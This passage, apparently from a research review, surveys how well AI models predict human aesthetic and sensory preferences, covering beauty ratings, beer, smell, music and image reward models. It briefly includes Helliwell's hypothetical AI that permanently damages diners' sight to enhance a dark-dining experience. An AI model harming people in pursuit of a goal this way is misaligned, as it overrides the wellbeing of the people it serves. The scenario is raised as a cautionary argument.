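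Hullman and colleagues give a historical reason to distrust any fixed standard. In the sixteenth century, European collectors displayed paintings among skulls, stuffed animals and scientific instruments. Nineteenth-century museums put empty space around the works and arranged them into a story of progress, which taught visitors to look for something universally human in each one. According to Hullman and colleagues, this supposed universality put a European point of view at the center and hid differences between cultures. New kinds of art have also changed how people interpret all art. Today's raters may therefore agree partly because the same institutions taught them. If so, a model fitted to their ratings would record one period's habits as if they were human nature.

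This explanation is persuasive for paintings. It fits less well with the agreement between Americans and the Tsimane about faces, or with infants looking longer at the faces adults prefer, because institutions can hardly have produced all of that.

In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Alice Helliwell (2024) argues that people should not want AI to be fully aligned with human aesthetic values. Proposals for aligning AI usually aim at human values in general, so they include aesthetic values whether or not anyone had those in mind. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#14 Alice Helliwell*, she explains that an AI that always supplied what people think they want would leave no room for another artist like Van Gogh, whose work people learned to value only later. A system that infers values from present preferences and behaviour cannot find a value nobody has noticed yet.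 She also thinks AI might help create such values. Early image generators put extra fingers on hands and facial features in the wrong places, which no human artist would have done by mistake, and some artists found this strangeness worth exploring.

She would let an AI depart from human taste, but not in ways that harm people. She supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate alignment, in which an AI shares some human values but not all of them. Some restaurants serve dinner in the dark to sharpen the other senses. In one of her thought experiments, an inventive AI decides to improve on the idea by permanently damaging the diners' sight.

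Helliwell's interviewers asked whether Van Gogh's paintings might have met a standard his contemporaries already held without knowing it. She answered that an AI would still have no access to such hidden values. An AI could get some access, though, by occasionally showing people unfamiliar work and waiting to see what they come to love, roughly as galleries do. An AI that respects people's wish to be surprised is also aligned with them in a broader sense. Her argument is therefore strong against systems that match current ratings but weaker against alignment in general.

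A practical reply to all these critics is that somebody has to choose a default. A person who types "a house by the sea" has not specified the light, style or mood, but the system must still produce a picture, and no picture is neutral. If the developers know nothing else about this person, a picture that most people like is a sensible guess.

Guo and colleagues largely accept this. They allow a system to follow general preferences by default, as long as it obeys a user who explicitly asks for something else. They add that some current image generators do well at both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures, so a system can serve the minority without serving the majority less well.

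*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how attractive images are. Researchers widely fine-tune image generators on a collection of images that it scored above 6.5. One model's scores can therefore shape the default aesthetic of many systems whose users have never heard of it.

How much a new user loses when a system defaults to average taste depends on what they are looking at. For ordinary photographs, they lose little. For abstract art, even a perfect average would correlate with one person's ratings at only about 0.43. For the tenth of LAPIS raters whose weights run counter to the population's, the average would tend to put the artworks they like least at the top. A system that recommends art therefore has good reason to ask a new user for twenty ratings before it settles on what to recommend.

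## How well general vision models predict beauty ratings

On one view, any network trained on general vision tasks already has most of the features needed to predict average taste, and people's ratings serve only to weight those features. Conwell and colleagues tested this view on a large scale. Their results support it for average ratings of photographs, but much less for art, individual people's ratings and new kinds of picture.

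### How the test worked

The researchers collected 180 networks, most of them trained to recognise objects or trained on unlabelled pictures. The researchers used two sets of pictures, OASIS and Vessel. OASIS contains 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. Hundreds of people had rated these for beauty, for how good or bad the pictures made them feel, and for how aroused they felt. The Vessel set has more than 500 pictures of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

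For every layer of every network, the researchers recorded the activity that each picture produced. Some layers produce an enormous number of features, so they compressed these to 5,830 by a random projection, which roughly preserves how far apart any two pictures are. They then fitted a linear readout by ridge regression, which picks the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ · Σw²

Here y is a picture's actual average rating, ŷ is the predicted one, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. There are far more weights than pictures, so without the penalty the readout could match almost any set of 899 ratings exactly and still predict the 900th badly. To test the readout, the researchers left out one picture, fitted the weights to the rest, predicted the missing rating, and repeated this for every picture.

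Each network's score came from its best layer. Choosing that layer by its score on the same pictures slightly inflates every network's score.

### What the good predictors had in common

The best purely visual network, a ConvNeXt model trained to classify 14 million images, accounted for 73% of the explainable variance. The best version of CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching pictures with captions, reached 87%. These figures aren't for beauty alone, because they are averages over ratings of beauty, arousal and how good or bad the feeling was in OASIS, and of beauty in the Vessel set. They also use the more generous correction for noise, which squares the reliability.

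On beauty ratings in OASIS, the typical object-recognition network came closer to the group's average than 74% of the individual raters did, and in the Vessel set it came closer than all of them. This doesn't make the network a better judge than a person, because the researchers fitted its readout to the group's averages, while the raters reported only what they themselves found beautiful.

Training greatly improved the predictions. The researchers compared 72 object-recognition networks with copies that had random weights, and no random copy beat its trained counterpart on any rating. Deeper layers also predicted better, with the correlation rising by 0.42 on average from the first layer to the last. The best layer for beauty in OASIS was typically about 96% of the way through the network. Early layers mostly respond to features like edges and patches of colour, so average beauty seems to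 depend a good deal on features that later layers detect.

Networks trained without category labels predicted beauty ratings as well as those trained on the same images with labels, with mean correlations of 0.688 and 0.685. The training task and images did matter. Among 24 networks with the same design, all trained on the same 4.5 million indoor scenes, those trained to recognise objects or scenes gave the best predictions, ahead of those trained to find edges or estimate depth. But all 24 did substantially worse than networks of the same design trained on more varied pictures.

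This is good evidence that the useful features come from learning about the visible world. It conflicts with an experiment by Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024), *The Spontaneous Emergence of “A Sense of Beauty”*, which Petrova (2026) covered for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*. Shu, Xu and colleagues generated faces of Asian women, edited each one in steps to make it more or less beautiful, and showed the results to a network with random weights. In the network's last convolutional layer, 2.4% of the units responded to the level of beauty but not to the direction the face was turned. A classifier given the activity of such units could tell which of two faces had the higher level of beauty. It also did better than chance on photographs of 200 real women.

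Human judgments had already entered this experiment in two places. The researchers used existing beauty labels to work out how to edit the faces, and they trained the classifier to make the comparisons. When 40 people chose between two faces with the same level of beauty, the classifier could not reliably predict the choice. The 2.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers' threshold would select about 1% of units by chance. The selective units were most common in the first layer, so many of them may have responded only to changes in texture or contrast that the editing introduced.

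A trained copy of the same network had fewer of these units, 1.39%. Trained networks predicted beauty much better than untrained ones in the larger study, so the number of "beauty-selective" units is a poor measure of how well a network's features predict beauty.

### Paintings and unusual tastes

In the Vessel set, the average correlation was 0.88 for faces but 0.45 for art. Among the OASIS photographs, however, those of people were the hardest to predict, perhaps because viewers react to what the people in them are doing.

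Much of the difficulty of predicting ratings of art comes from disagreement among the raters. One person's ratings of the artworks correlated with everyone else's average at only 0.275, compared with 0.575 for landscapes, so the average rating of an artwork is noisy. After correction for this noise, the best CLIP model accounted for 92% of the explainable variance in art (95% interval 64% to 120%). The best network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accounted for 62% (25% to 98%). These intervals are too wide to establish how much harder art is for a network.

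Individual ratings were harder to predict than average ratings. When the researchers fitted a separate readout to each person's ratings of about 224 OASIS pictures, the mean correlation for beauty was 0.43, and individual correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.67. People whose ratings were closer to the group's tended to be easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.68 between typicality and predictability.

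One explanation is that the networks lack the features that people with unusual tastes respond to. Another is that some of these people rated carelessly. A careless rater would disagree with the group and be hard to predict even if the network had every relevant feature.

Work by Jadhav and colleagues suggests that the features contain some information about unusual tastes. For the 50 raters of photographs who agreed least with the crowd, a readout that used only other people's ratings reached a rank correlation of 0.457 with the raters' own, and one fitted only to a hundred of each person's own ratings reached 0.464. Combining the two gave 0.524. For artworks, where tastes differ more, a hundred personal ratings raised the correlation from 0.421 to 0.627. The method estimates how a new user differs from the average based on how earlier raters differed from it, so it helps least with someone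 whose taste resembles nobody else's.

*What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* reduced a model's features to eleven named properties, such as colour harmony, symmetry and lighting, and fitted each person's readout to those alone. For photographs, the correlation with people's ratings fell only slightly, from 0.611 to 0.597. For artworks, it fell from 0.568 to 0.468. People's tastes in art therefore seem to depend on things that the model's features include but the eleven properties leave out.

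### Taking a readout to new pictures

Conwell and colleagues also fitted readouts to one set of pictures and tested them on the other. When they used only the landscapes in each set, the correlation was 0.45 in one direction and 0.47 in the other. A readout fitted to the Vessel landscapes reached 0.31 across all the OASIS categories, but one fitted to the Vessel faces reached only 0.055, which makes it almost useless.

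A readout fitted to ratings of faces can fail on landscapes even if people judge both by the same standard. Suppose people rate everything by adding its greenery to its symmetry. Some landscapes have greenery of 1, 2 and 3 and no symmetry, so people rate them 1, 2 and 3. A readout fitted to these ratings gives greenery a weight of 1 and symmetry a weight of 0, because symmetry never varied. It then gives the same score to three buildings with no greenery and symmetry of 1, 2 and 3, although people rate them 1, 2 and 3 by the same formula. Similarly, a readout fitted to photographs of faces can't learn how much people like waterfalls, because the photographs don't vary in that feature.

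Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026), in *XPASS-Vis*, tested whether a model of one person's taste transfers between kinds of picture. Each of their 129 participants rated about 200 artworks, 200 fashion photographs and 200 landscapes. Models trained on a person's ratings of one kind of picture predicted that person's ratings of another kind with a mean rank correlation of 0.145, compared with 0.470 when the training and test pictures were of the same kind.

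The researchers then gave the model unrated pictures of the new kind and adjusted it to represent both kinds in statistically similar ways. The best methods raised the correlation to about 0.28 without any new ratings. So part of the original failure came from how the model represented unfamiliar pictures. The rest may have the same cause, or people may judge dresses and mountains by different standards.

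This is the kind of extrapolation that worries Manheim, and here it works badly even though the new pictures differ little from the rated ones. A network trained on millions of photographs has features that represent landscapes well, but the weights that turn those features into predicted beauty ratings are fitted to a few hundred rated pictures, which may not vary in the ways that matter for the next set.

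### What captions add

Differences in training data might explain CLIP's lead over the purely visual networks, so the lead isn't clear evidence that beauty depends partly on language. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, while most of the networks it beat learned from little more than a million pictures. Its captions may also have included people's judgments of beauty. A network that learns to match sunsets with the words "a beautiful sunset" has in effect been trained on some ratings.

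The SLIP models allow a fairer comparison because they share a design and a training set of 15 million captioned pictures. Some learn from the pictures alone, some learn to match pictures with captions, and some do both. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) compared how well they predicted beauty ratings in OASIS. Models that only matched pictures with captions explained one percentage point more of the explainable variance, on average, than models that learned from pictures alone, and the difference was not significant. Models that did both explained about seven points more than the picture-only models.

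Language therefore seems to help a little. Even the seven points may not all come from language, since the models that gained them were trained on two tasks instead of one. In the earlier study of all the ratings, the largest OpenAI model was 12 points ahead of the largest SLIP model trained both ways. Both models had captions, so that lead probably has more to do with the number and variety of the pictures. A network trained on about a billion pictures, with no labels or captions, still accounted for 75% of the explainable variance in beauty.

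The follow-up by Conwell and colleagues also asked how much of a picture's beauty survives translation into words. They had a program write a caption for each photograph from CLIP's features, passed the caption through the language model GPT-2, and fitted a readout to GPT-2's features. These are the shares of explainable variance in beauty for several versions of the experiment:

| What the readout had to work with | Explainable variance in beauty |
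|---|---|
| CLIP's visual features | 85% |
| GPT-2's features for the caption | 39% |
| A count of the words in the caption | 19% |
| Features from the best combination of captioner and language model | 60% |

A plain description of a photograph, such as "a beach at sunset" or "a blocked drain", is evidently enough for a reasonable guess at how beautiful people will find it. The visual features predict considerably more, which fits the experience of gallery visitors who can't explain what makes a painting beautiful. But the captions were short and machine-generated, so the gap between 60% and 85% doesn't measure the limits of language, and a skilled writer's descriptions might close some of it.

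When GPT-2 received CLIP's visual features directly instead of a caption, its own processing did not improve the predictions. The readout predicted beauty ratings about as well from GPT-2's layers as from CLIP's.

### Is beauty in the picture or in the viewer's history?

If average taste depends on general perception, people from different cultures should agree about abstract pictures. In *Universal Beauty of Abstract Artwork Predicted by Artificial Neural Network Models*, Yu, Raghavan and colleagues (2025) asked 422 Western and 195 Eastern participants to rate red, green and grey versions of abstract ink-blob paintings by LaoZhu. Agreement was high, and the Western participants, who knew the style less well, were about as consistent as the Eastern participants. Paintings got higher ratings when they produced less average activity in the middle layers of an object-recognition network. A preprint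 on the same question, *Universal Beauty of Abstract Art Predicted by Deep Neural Networks*, interprets this as a preference for pictures that take less energy to process.

The agreement is surprising given the Vienna study, in which any two women barely agreed about abstract art. The materials may explain some of the agreement, since a widely shared liking for certain colours would be enough to produce it when the images include several colour versions of the same painting. The averages may also hide disagreement between individuals. The mixed results on sparsity are a reason not to generalise the energy explanation from a single set of ink blots.

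Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, reports another sign that beauty is partly a property of the picture. Networks trained on different data represented aesthetic images, but not unaesthetic ones, in more similar ways. This is roughly what one would hope for under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. The similarity could also arise because admired pictures tend to have a clear subject and good light, which may make them easier for any network to represent.

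The learning theory of aesthetics gives the viewer a larger role. It holds that something appeals most when it is close enough to what a person knows to make sense and new enough to teach them something. Vessel, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal*, trained 24 people to tell Henri Martin's paintings from Alfred Sisley's. Half practised on one range of the two painters' work and half on another. On a later day, each person judged 80 paintings, some from the range they had practised on and some from the other.

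The training changed how people saw the paintings. Works just outside the range they had practised on seemed more unique than works further away. People also tended to find a painting more appealing if they rated it as more unique (a correlation of 0.33) and, to a lesser extent, if it felt familiar (0.15). These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the training made any painting more appealing. People may also call a painting unique because they like it.

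If the theory is right, a network with fixed features and weights will miss part of taste however good its features are, because viewers value the same painting differently as they learn. The researchers are trying to address this by training networks on the same paintings as the participants. The networks learned to tell the painters apart, but the researchers are still looking for something in them that tracks people's ratings.

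### From a good readout to a simple taste

Conwell and colleagues call the reasoning behind their method "representational sufficiency". If a linear readout of a vision model's features predicts beauty ratings well, then the brain needs nothing more sophisticated than a weighted sum of similar features to judge beauty. That is a fair conclusion about average ratings of ordinary photographs, for the share of the variance that the readout captures. The brain may still judge beauty in a quite different way that usually gives the same answer.

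The reasoning gives Q Home some support, but less than it might seem. Given a good set of visual features, describing average beauty takes only one more weighted sum. But those features come from a network with millions of weights, trained on millions of pictures. Charlie Steiner's point about the language of description implies that average taste may be simple to describe only for a system that already has such features.

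A high correlation also needs a control, because a flexible readout can predict ratings surprisingly well from features that mean very little. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, provide one for image quality, meaning how well a camera captured a scene rather than how beautiful it is. They fitted readouts to 2,000 rated photographs. A readout using features from a small vision-language model had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. One using features from a copy of the model's visual part with random weights still reached 0.56. The difference between these figures reflects what the network has learned.

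The same experiment shows that a network can contain information without fully using it in its answers. When the researchers asked the small model whether each photograph was good or poor, its answers reached only 0.64. Compared with people's ratings, its answers favoured colourful pictures too much and sharp ones too little. The researchers then used the rated photographs to rewrite a single unit in the model's last layer, and its answers improved to 0.80.

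Some models predict people's ratings well when asked to rate images directly. Jadhav and colleagues had six vision-language models rate photographs from 1 to 10 and averaged their expected scores, without fitting them to human ratings. These averages had a rank correlation of 0.835 with people's average ratings. The models did much worse at predicting individual people's ratings of artworks, with a correlation of 0.281. They were also trained on a great deal of human writing about pictures, so their success with photographs is not evidence that vision alone leads to human taste.

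A readout that works very well on one kind of picture may fail on another. Li and colleagues fitted quality readouts to ordinary photographs, and these readouts were much better than the models' own answers when tested on more ordinary photographs. But on pictures with artificial distortions, the small model's readout was no better than its own answers, and the readouts for two larger models were worse than theirs.

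## Predicting what people enjoy in food, smell and music

A vision model receives much the same input as the eye, which may be why it predicts beauty ratings of photographs so well. Few AI systems have anything like a tongue or a nose, so a model usually has to use chemical measurements or what people have written to predict what people enjoy eating or smelling.

### From the chemistry of a beer to its reviews

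For *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* (2024), Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers, including alcohol, acidity and small amounts of fruity compounds called esters. A panel of 16 trained tasters scored the beers, served in black glasses. The researchers also collected about 180,000 reviews of the same beers from the website RateBeer. They fitted ten kinds of model to data from 175 of the beers and tested the models on the other 75.

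The best model was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. It predicted the reviewers' average appreciation with an R² of 0.67. A weighted sum was nearly as good when the researchers penalised large weights, with an R² of 0.64 averaged over all the review scores, compared with 0.69 for gradient boosting. Without the penalty, a weighted sum fitted the 175 training beers perfectly but did far worse on new beers than guessing the mean every time.

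Some of the 0.67 probably comes from easy distinctions. RateBeer's reviewers are mostly enthusiasts who give low scores to lagers and alcohol-free beers, and a model can identify an alcohol-free beer from one measurement. Adding each beer's style to the model's inputs did not improve its predictions, probably because the chemical measurements already indicate the style. The 0.67 combines easy comparisons, such as a blond beer with an alcohol-free one, and harder ones, such as two blond beers.

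R² was only 0.09 for the trained tasters' appreciation scores. Noise may explain much of the difference, since each beer averaged about 700 reviews but had at most 16 tasters. The two groups also seem to have liked different beers, as their appreciation scores correlated at only 0.29. Reviewers tended to give more expensive beers higher scores (a correlation of 0.49). This tendency was weaker among the tasters (0.19), who couldn't see what they were drinking.

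The researchers then tested the model's predictions by adding a mixture of compounds it associated with high appreciation, including ethyl acetate, lactic acid and alcohol, to a blond beer. Trained tasters significantly preferred the altered beer to the original. They still preferred it to the original when the researchers left the alcohol out of the mixture, and a similar mixture improved an alcohol-free beer. Each comparison had only 13 or 20 responses, so a significant preference required at least 11 of 13 or 15 of 20 to favour the altered beer.

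This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the beer and people liked it more. But they added the compounds together, so the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered. They also compared the altered beer with unaltered beer, not with a mixture that an experienced brewer might have chosen without a model.

The model has a flaw much like that of the straight line fitted to the dessert ratings. As the concentration of a liked compound rises, the predicted appreciation levels off and never falls. But too much ethyl acetate smells of nail polish, and too much methanethiol, another compound that raised the model's predictions, smells of rotten cabbage. Breweries rarely sell beer with that much of either, so the model had no examples to learn from. A program that used this model to design beers could keep adding ethyl acetate without lowering the predicted appreciation.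 The researchers avoided the problem by staying within concentrations found in beers of the same style and asking people to taste the result, much as Manheim says cooks have always done.

*Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers* reports much higher accuracy. Its models predicted how much one group of consumers liked the flavour of 18 lagers, and explained at least 93% of the variance in cross-validation, which tests predictions on beers left out of the fitting. But 18 beers are very few for models that choose among so many chemical measurements, so the Belgian result is a safer guide to how well such a model would do on a new beer.

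### From a molecule to a smell

Chemists can describe a molecule exactly and still not know what it smells like. The two forms of carvone are mirror images, yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. *Machine Learning for Scent* (2019) gives examples of similar molecules that smell different and very different molecules that smell similar.

It used a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of atoms connected by bonds. In a typical network of this kind, each atom starts with a list of numbers describing it. The network updates each atom's list using its neighbours' lists, and after a few rounds each list also describes the atom's surroundings. The network then combines the lists into one for the whole molecule and uses it to predict which words, such as "fruity" or "sulfurous", experts would apply to the smell. A later network of this type, the Principal Odor Map,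 described smells about as well as people do.

These networks still lack some of the information needed to predict a smell. A plain graph of atoms and bonds is the same for both forms of carvone, so a network can tell them apart only if its input also includes their shape. *GraphNOSE* (2026) points out that some molecules smell different at different concentrations, which a network cannot predict from structure alone.

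Predicting which words people use for a smell is also different from predicting whether they like it. Many researchers study pleasantness using ratings from *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules* (Keller and Vosshall, 2016), in which 55 people smelled 480 molecules at two concentrations. According to *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026), even fairly simple models can predict pleasantness from a molecule's physical and chemical properties. *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose* used readings from chemical sensors instead of a description of the molecule. Its predictions for new smells were about as accurate as predictions based on one more person's opinion, and they held for both Israeli and Ethiopian participants.

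General models of chemistry have so far been less useful for smell than general vision models are for beauty. Huang and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, tested two, MoLFormer and ChemBERTa, which learned from large collections of molecules without any information about smell. For every pair of molecules, they measured how differently people had rated the two for intensity, pleasantness and familiarity, and how far apart the two were in the model's features. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

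| Comparison | First set of ratings (476 molecules) | Second set of ratings (73 molecules) |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the raters with the other half | 0.743 | 0.855 |
| MoLFormer with people | 0.019 | 0.116 |
| ChemBERTa with people | 0.022 | 0.127 |
| Best conventional description of the molecules, with people | 0.056 | 0.158 |

The general models predicted the ratings no better than descriptions that chemists had designed by hand. Adding MoLFormer's features to those descriptions did not clearly improve the predictions either.

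Comparing distances is a stricter test than a linear readout, because every feature affects the distances, while a readout can give irrelevant features no weight. A model could therefore do badly in this table and still contain useful information about pleasantness. The gap between people and models also looks larger than it should, because human agreement was measured by splitting one group of raters in half, and both halves followed the same procedure. When Huang and Sun compared the two sets of ratings on the 63 molecules that appear in both, the correlation between the human distances was only 0.331.

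One likely reason for the difference from vision is that a photograph contains the light patterns the eye would receive, whereas a molecular structure doesn't show which receptors in the nose it will activate. Also, most things people smell are mixtures. Huang and Sun tested predictions for mixtures whose ingredients were all new to the model and found no clear benefit from the general models, though they had only 20 such mixtures.

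### Do people agree about smells?

Different cultures rank smells in a similar order. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, had 394 people rate 11 smells. The raters were Scots, Pakistanis, Dani from the Papuan highlands, and Hadza from Tanzania, many of whom hunt and gather. The average rank correlation between cultures was 0.79. Fish came last in all four, but the Hadza gave it 48.5 out of 100 and the Pakistanis 14. Some of that difference may be because the Hadza chose from three answers and everyone else from five.

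A high rank correlation is not surprising with only 11 smells, ranging from fish to strawberry. A broader study, *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*, measured 12 aspects of how people in 16 regions perceived smells. Region explained between 8% and 10% of the variance. Pleasantness depended less on region than intensity did.

People still differ in which smells they like. Kowal and colleagues cite a survey of over 1.4 million people in which individuals differed much more than countries did. They also cite evidence that people can find the same smell more or less pleasant when its label changes. A model given only the molecule cannot predict that change.

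### The same chord in Boston and the Amazon

Musical intervals show unusually clearly that people can hear the same feature and value it differently. An interval is consonant, in the Western sense, when its notes seem to fit together. This depends partly on *harmonicity*, which is how closely the frequencies in a sound match the multiples of a single frequency. For example, 200 and 300 hertz are both multiples of 100 hertz. It also depends on *roughness*, a rapid fluctuation that people hear when two frequencies are too close together for the ear to separate.

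*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* compared listeners in Boston with the Tsimane. Both groups tended to hear the notes of consonant intervals as a single sound, but only the Boston listeners found these intervals more pleasant than dissonant ones. With synthetic notes, their preference for consonance was 1.21 standard deviations, while that of the Tsimane was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

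According to a review, *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, the Tsimane share the Western dislike of roughness (interference between close frequencies), and can hear harmonicity but do not prefer it. Japanese listeners judge consonance much as Western listeners do, but Indian listeners do not. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* distinguishes people's automatic dislike of roughness from what they say about it.

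In linear-readout terms, the Tsimane seem to have the harmonicity feature but give it a weight near zero. A model fitted to ratings from Boston could therefore have the right features and still mispredict ratings in the Amazon. Some researchers dispute how far the finding generalises. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes criticisms of the original Tsimane study's method and argues that a preference can vary with exposure to Western music and still have a biological basis.

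### Scoring music for listeners

Current models that score music are mostly used on short AI-generated clips, because developers want to use the scores to improve music generators. To test a model, researchers ask people which of two clips they prefer and count how often the model gives that clip the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had 31 annotators compare about 4,000 pairs of music clips. They trained a model called CMI-RM on some of these comparisons and tested it on the rest, as well as on votes from Music Arena, a website where visitors compare generated clips. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a smaller model on other people's choices and ran the same two tests.

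| Model | Annotators' choices | Music Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| SongEval-RM (2025), trained on musicians' ratings | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), a general model | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025), a general model | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| CMI-RM (2026) | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| TuneJury (2026) | 71.4% | 71.9% |

CMI-RM had an advantage in predicting the annotators' choices because it had trained on other choices from the same collection. On Music Arena, it was no better than the 2025 model trained on musicians' ratings. The newer of the two Gemini models did slightly worse than the older one, so general progress in AI does not automatically bring better judgments of music.

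These scores are close to what a person might score. When three annotators rejudged the test pairs, they agreed with the original choices about which clip was more musical only 75.2% of the time. A model that matches 78% of the choices is not necessarily a better judge than a person. It may have learned what most annotators prefer, while each person's choices also reflect individual taste and error.

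TuneJury shows that only a small part of such a model has to learn from preferences. Kim and colleagues took features from general audio networks, which they left unchanged, and trained only a small network on top. Trained on 17,554 pairs, the model correctly predicted 70.9% of choices in their own test. When they removed the largest source of data, which left 5,074 pairs, accuracy fell only to 66.8%. A version that received the written request for the music but not the recording scored 51.5%, so nearly all the useful information was in the sound.

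A model that can predict which of two AI clips people prefer can't necessarily predict which music they love. In one test, people rated real recordings as more musical than the output of any of four generators, but TuneJury ranked the recordings third of the five. Its training data contained few comparisons with real music. Using TuneJury's scores to improve generators' output had mixed results. One generator's clips became more similar to a collection of real music and matched the written requests better. Another's scored higher but became less similar to the collection and matched the requests less well, though nobody asked listeners which versions they preferred.

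None of these models receives information about the listener, so they make the same prediction for someone who feels nothing when listening to music as for everyone else.

### What words contain about the senses

A language model trained on text has never received sounds or smells as input, but its training text contains an enormous number of descriptions of them. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were, for pitch, loudness, colours, consonants, tastes and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). The answers correlated with human judgments in all six. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' answers about colours. The answers about pitch produced a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together.

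These results are a minimum estimate of how much can be learned about the senses from language, since a better model might extract more from the same text. But they only cover similarity, and a model can correctly predict that lemon tastes more like lime than like bread without being able to predict which of them someone would enjoy.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found clearer limits. They compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words, such as how strongly people experience a "flower" by smelling it, or how positive the word is. The ratings of models trained without any sensory input (*grounding*) were closest to people's on properties unrelated to the senses or movement.

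An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, with GPT-4, which had also learned from images. For emotion and other less bodily properties, their median correlations with human ratings were 0.64 and 0.77. For the senses and movement, the correlations were lower, at 0.35 and 0.57. GPT-4 improved most on properties related to vision. For ratings of how strongly people experience a concept by sight, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Learning from images may have helped, but the two models differed in many other ways.

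The phrase "not recovered" in the later title is therefore too strong if it suggests that text contains nothing about the senses. Newer work also narrows the gap between models and people in some respects. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models gave ratings closer to people's. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's sensory ratings of words.

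The gap remains on a freer task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of concepts, and found that 21 language models grounded abstract concepts very differently from people. It also found features related to the senses and the body inside Google's Gemma models. As with photograph quality, a model may contain information that it doesn't fully use in its answers.

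The most direct test of pleasure comes from Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*. They gave 21 versions of language models the names of two molecules and asked which smelled more pleasant. The best versions were right 74.9% of the time. When models rated single molecules, the best correlation with human ratings was about 0.60. The models had not been fitted to any ratings for the task.

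Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model overall on the benchmark, scored 72.0% on pleasantness, almost as high as the best score. All 21 versions scored between 70% and 75%, and with 175 pairs, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Perhaps even the weaker models have learned the common knowledge about how pleasant these molecules smell, and little else about it is written down.

The models mostly seem to rely on what people have written about a substance. Across the whole benchmark, they scored about seven percentage points higher on average when given a molecule's name than when given a written code for its structure. They also judged mixtures badly. They treated pairs of mixtures with few molecules in common as smelling different, and so missed almost all of those that smelled alike.

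### Comparing the cases

The studies report different measures, but a correlation can be turned into a rough success rate. If predictions and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance of correctly ranking two randomly chosen items is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An R² of 0.67 implies a correlation of at least 0.82, which gives about 80% for beer. The music figures need no conversion.

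| What people judged | What the model received | Human judgments used for fitting | Correct choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, averaged over many reviewers (Schreurs and colleagues) | 226 chemical measurements | Reviews of 175 beers | About 80% |
| Beauty of photographs, averaged over many raters (Conwell and colleagues) | The photograph | Ratings of 899 photographs | About 77% |
| Pleasantness of single molecules, averaged over raters (Makri and colleagues) | The molecule's name | None | About 70% |
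| AI music, individual choices (Kim and colleagues) | The recording and a written request | 17,554 pairs | 70.9% |
| AI music, individual choices (Ma and colleagues) | The recording and any text, lyrics or sample music in the request | 6,647 pairs and ratings, plus 110,000 pairs labelled by another AI | 78.2% |

The order of the rows is weak evidence of which sense is easiest to model. The music models had a harder task because one person's choice between two clips is much noisier than an average over hundreds of people. The beer model needed only 175 examples, but each was the average of hundreds of reviews. The language models needed no new ratings because people had already expressed many of their judgments in the training text.

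A model can evidently predict average enjoyment without a human sense organ, as long as its input carries the relevant information. Recordings work well for music, thorough chemical analyses work fairly well for beer, and verbal descriptions can work for familiar smells. But if nobody has smelled a molecule, a model has no descriptions of its smell to learn from, and the general chemistry models tested so far are a poor substitute for asking someone to sniff it.

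## How reward models are built and how often they agree with people

Developers of image generators have collected far more human judgments than researchers who study beer or smell have. The developers pay annotators to choose between pictures, or record which picture a user keeps, and then train reward models on these choices. A reward model can then score new pictures without further human judgments.

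### From two pictures to a score

One well-documented example is HPSv3, which Ma, Shui and colleagues describe in *HPSv3* (2025). They ran each prompt, a written request such as "a lighthouse at dusk", through several image generators. Between 9 and 19 annotators saw each pair of pictures with its prompt and chose the picture they preferred. The annotators had to weigh detail, artistry, beauty and how well the picture matched the text, so their choices reflect both which picture looks better and which better answers the prompt.

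Suppose 14 of 15 annotators choose a. The pair enters the training data with the label "a preferred", which no longer includes the dissenting vote. A general vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, then processes each picture together with the prompt, and a small network on top turns its features into a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

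P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

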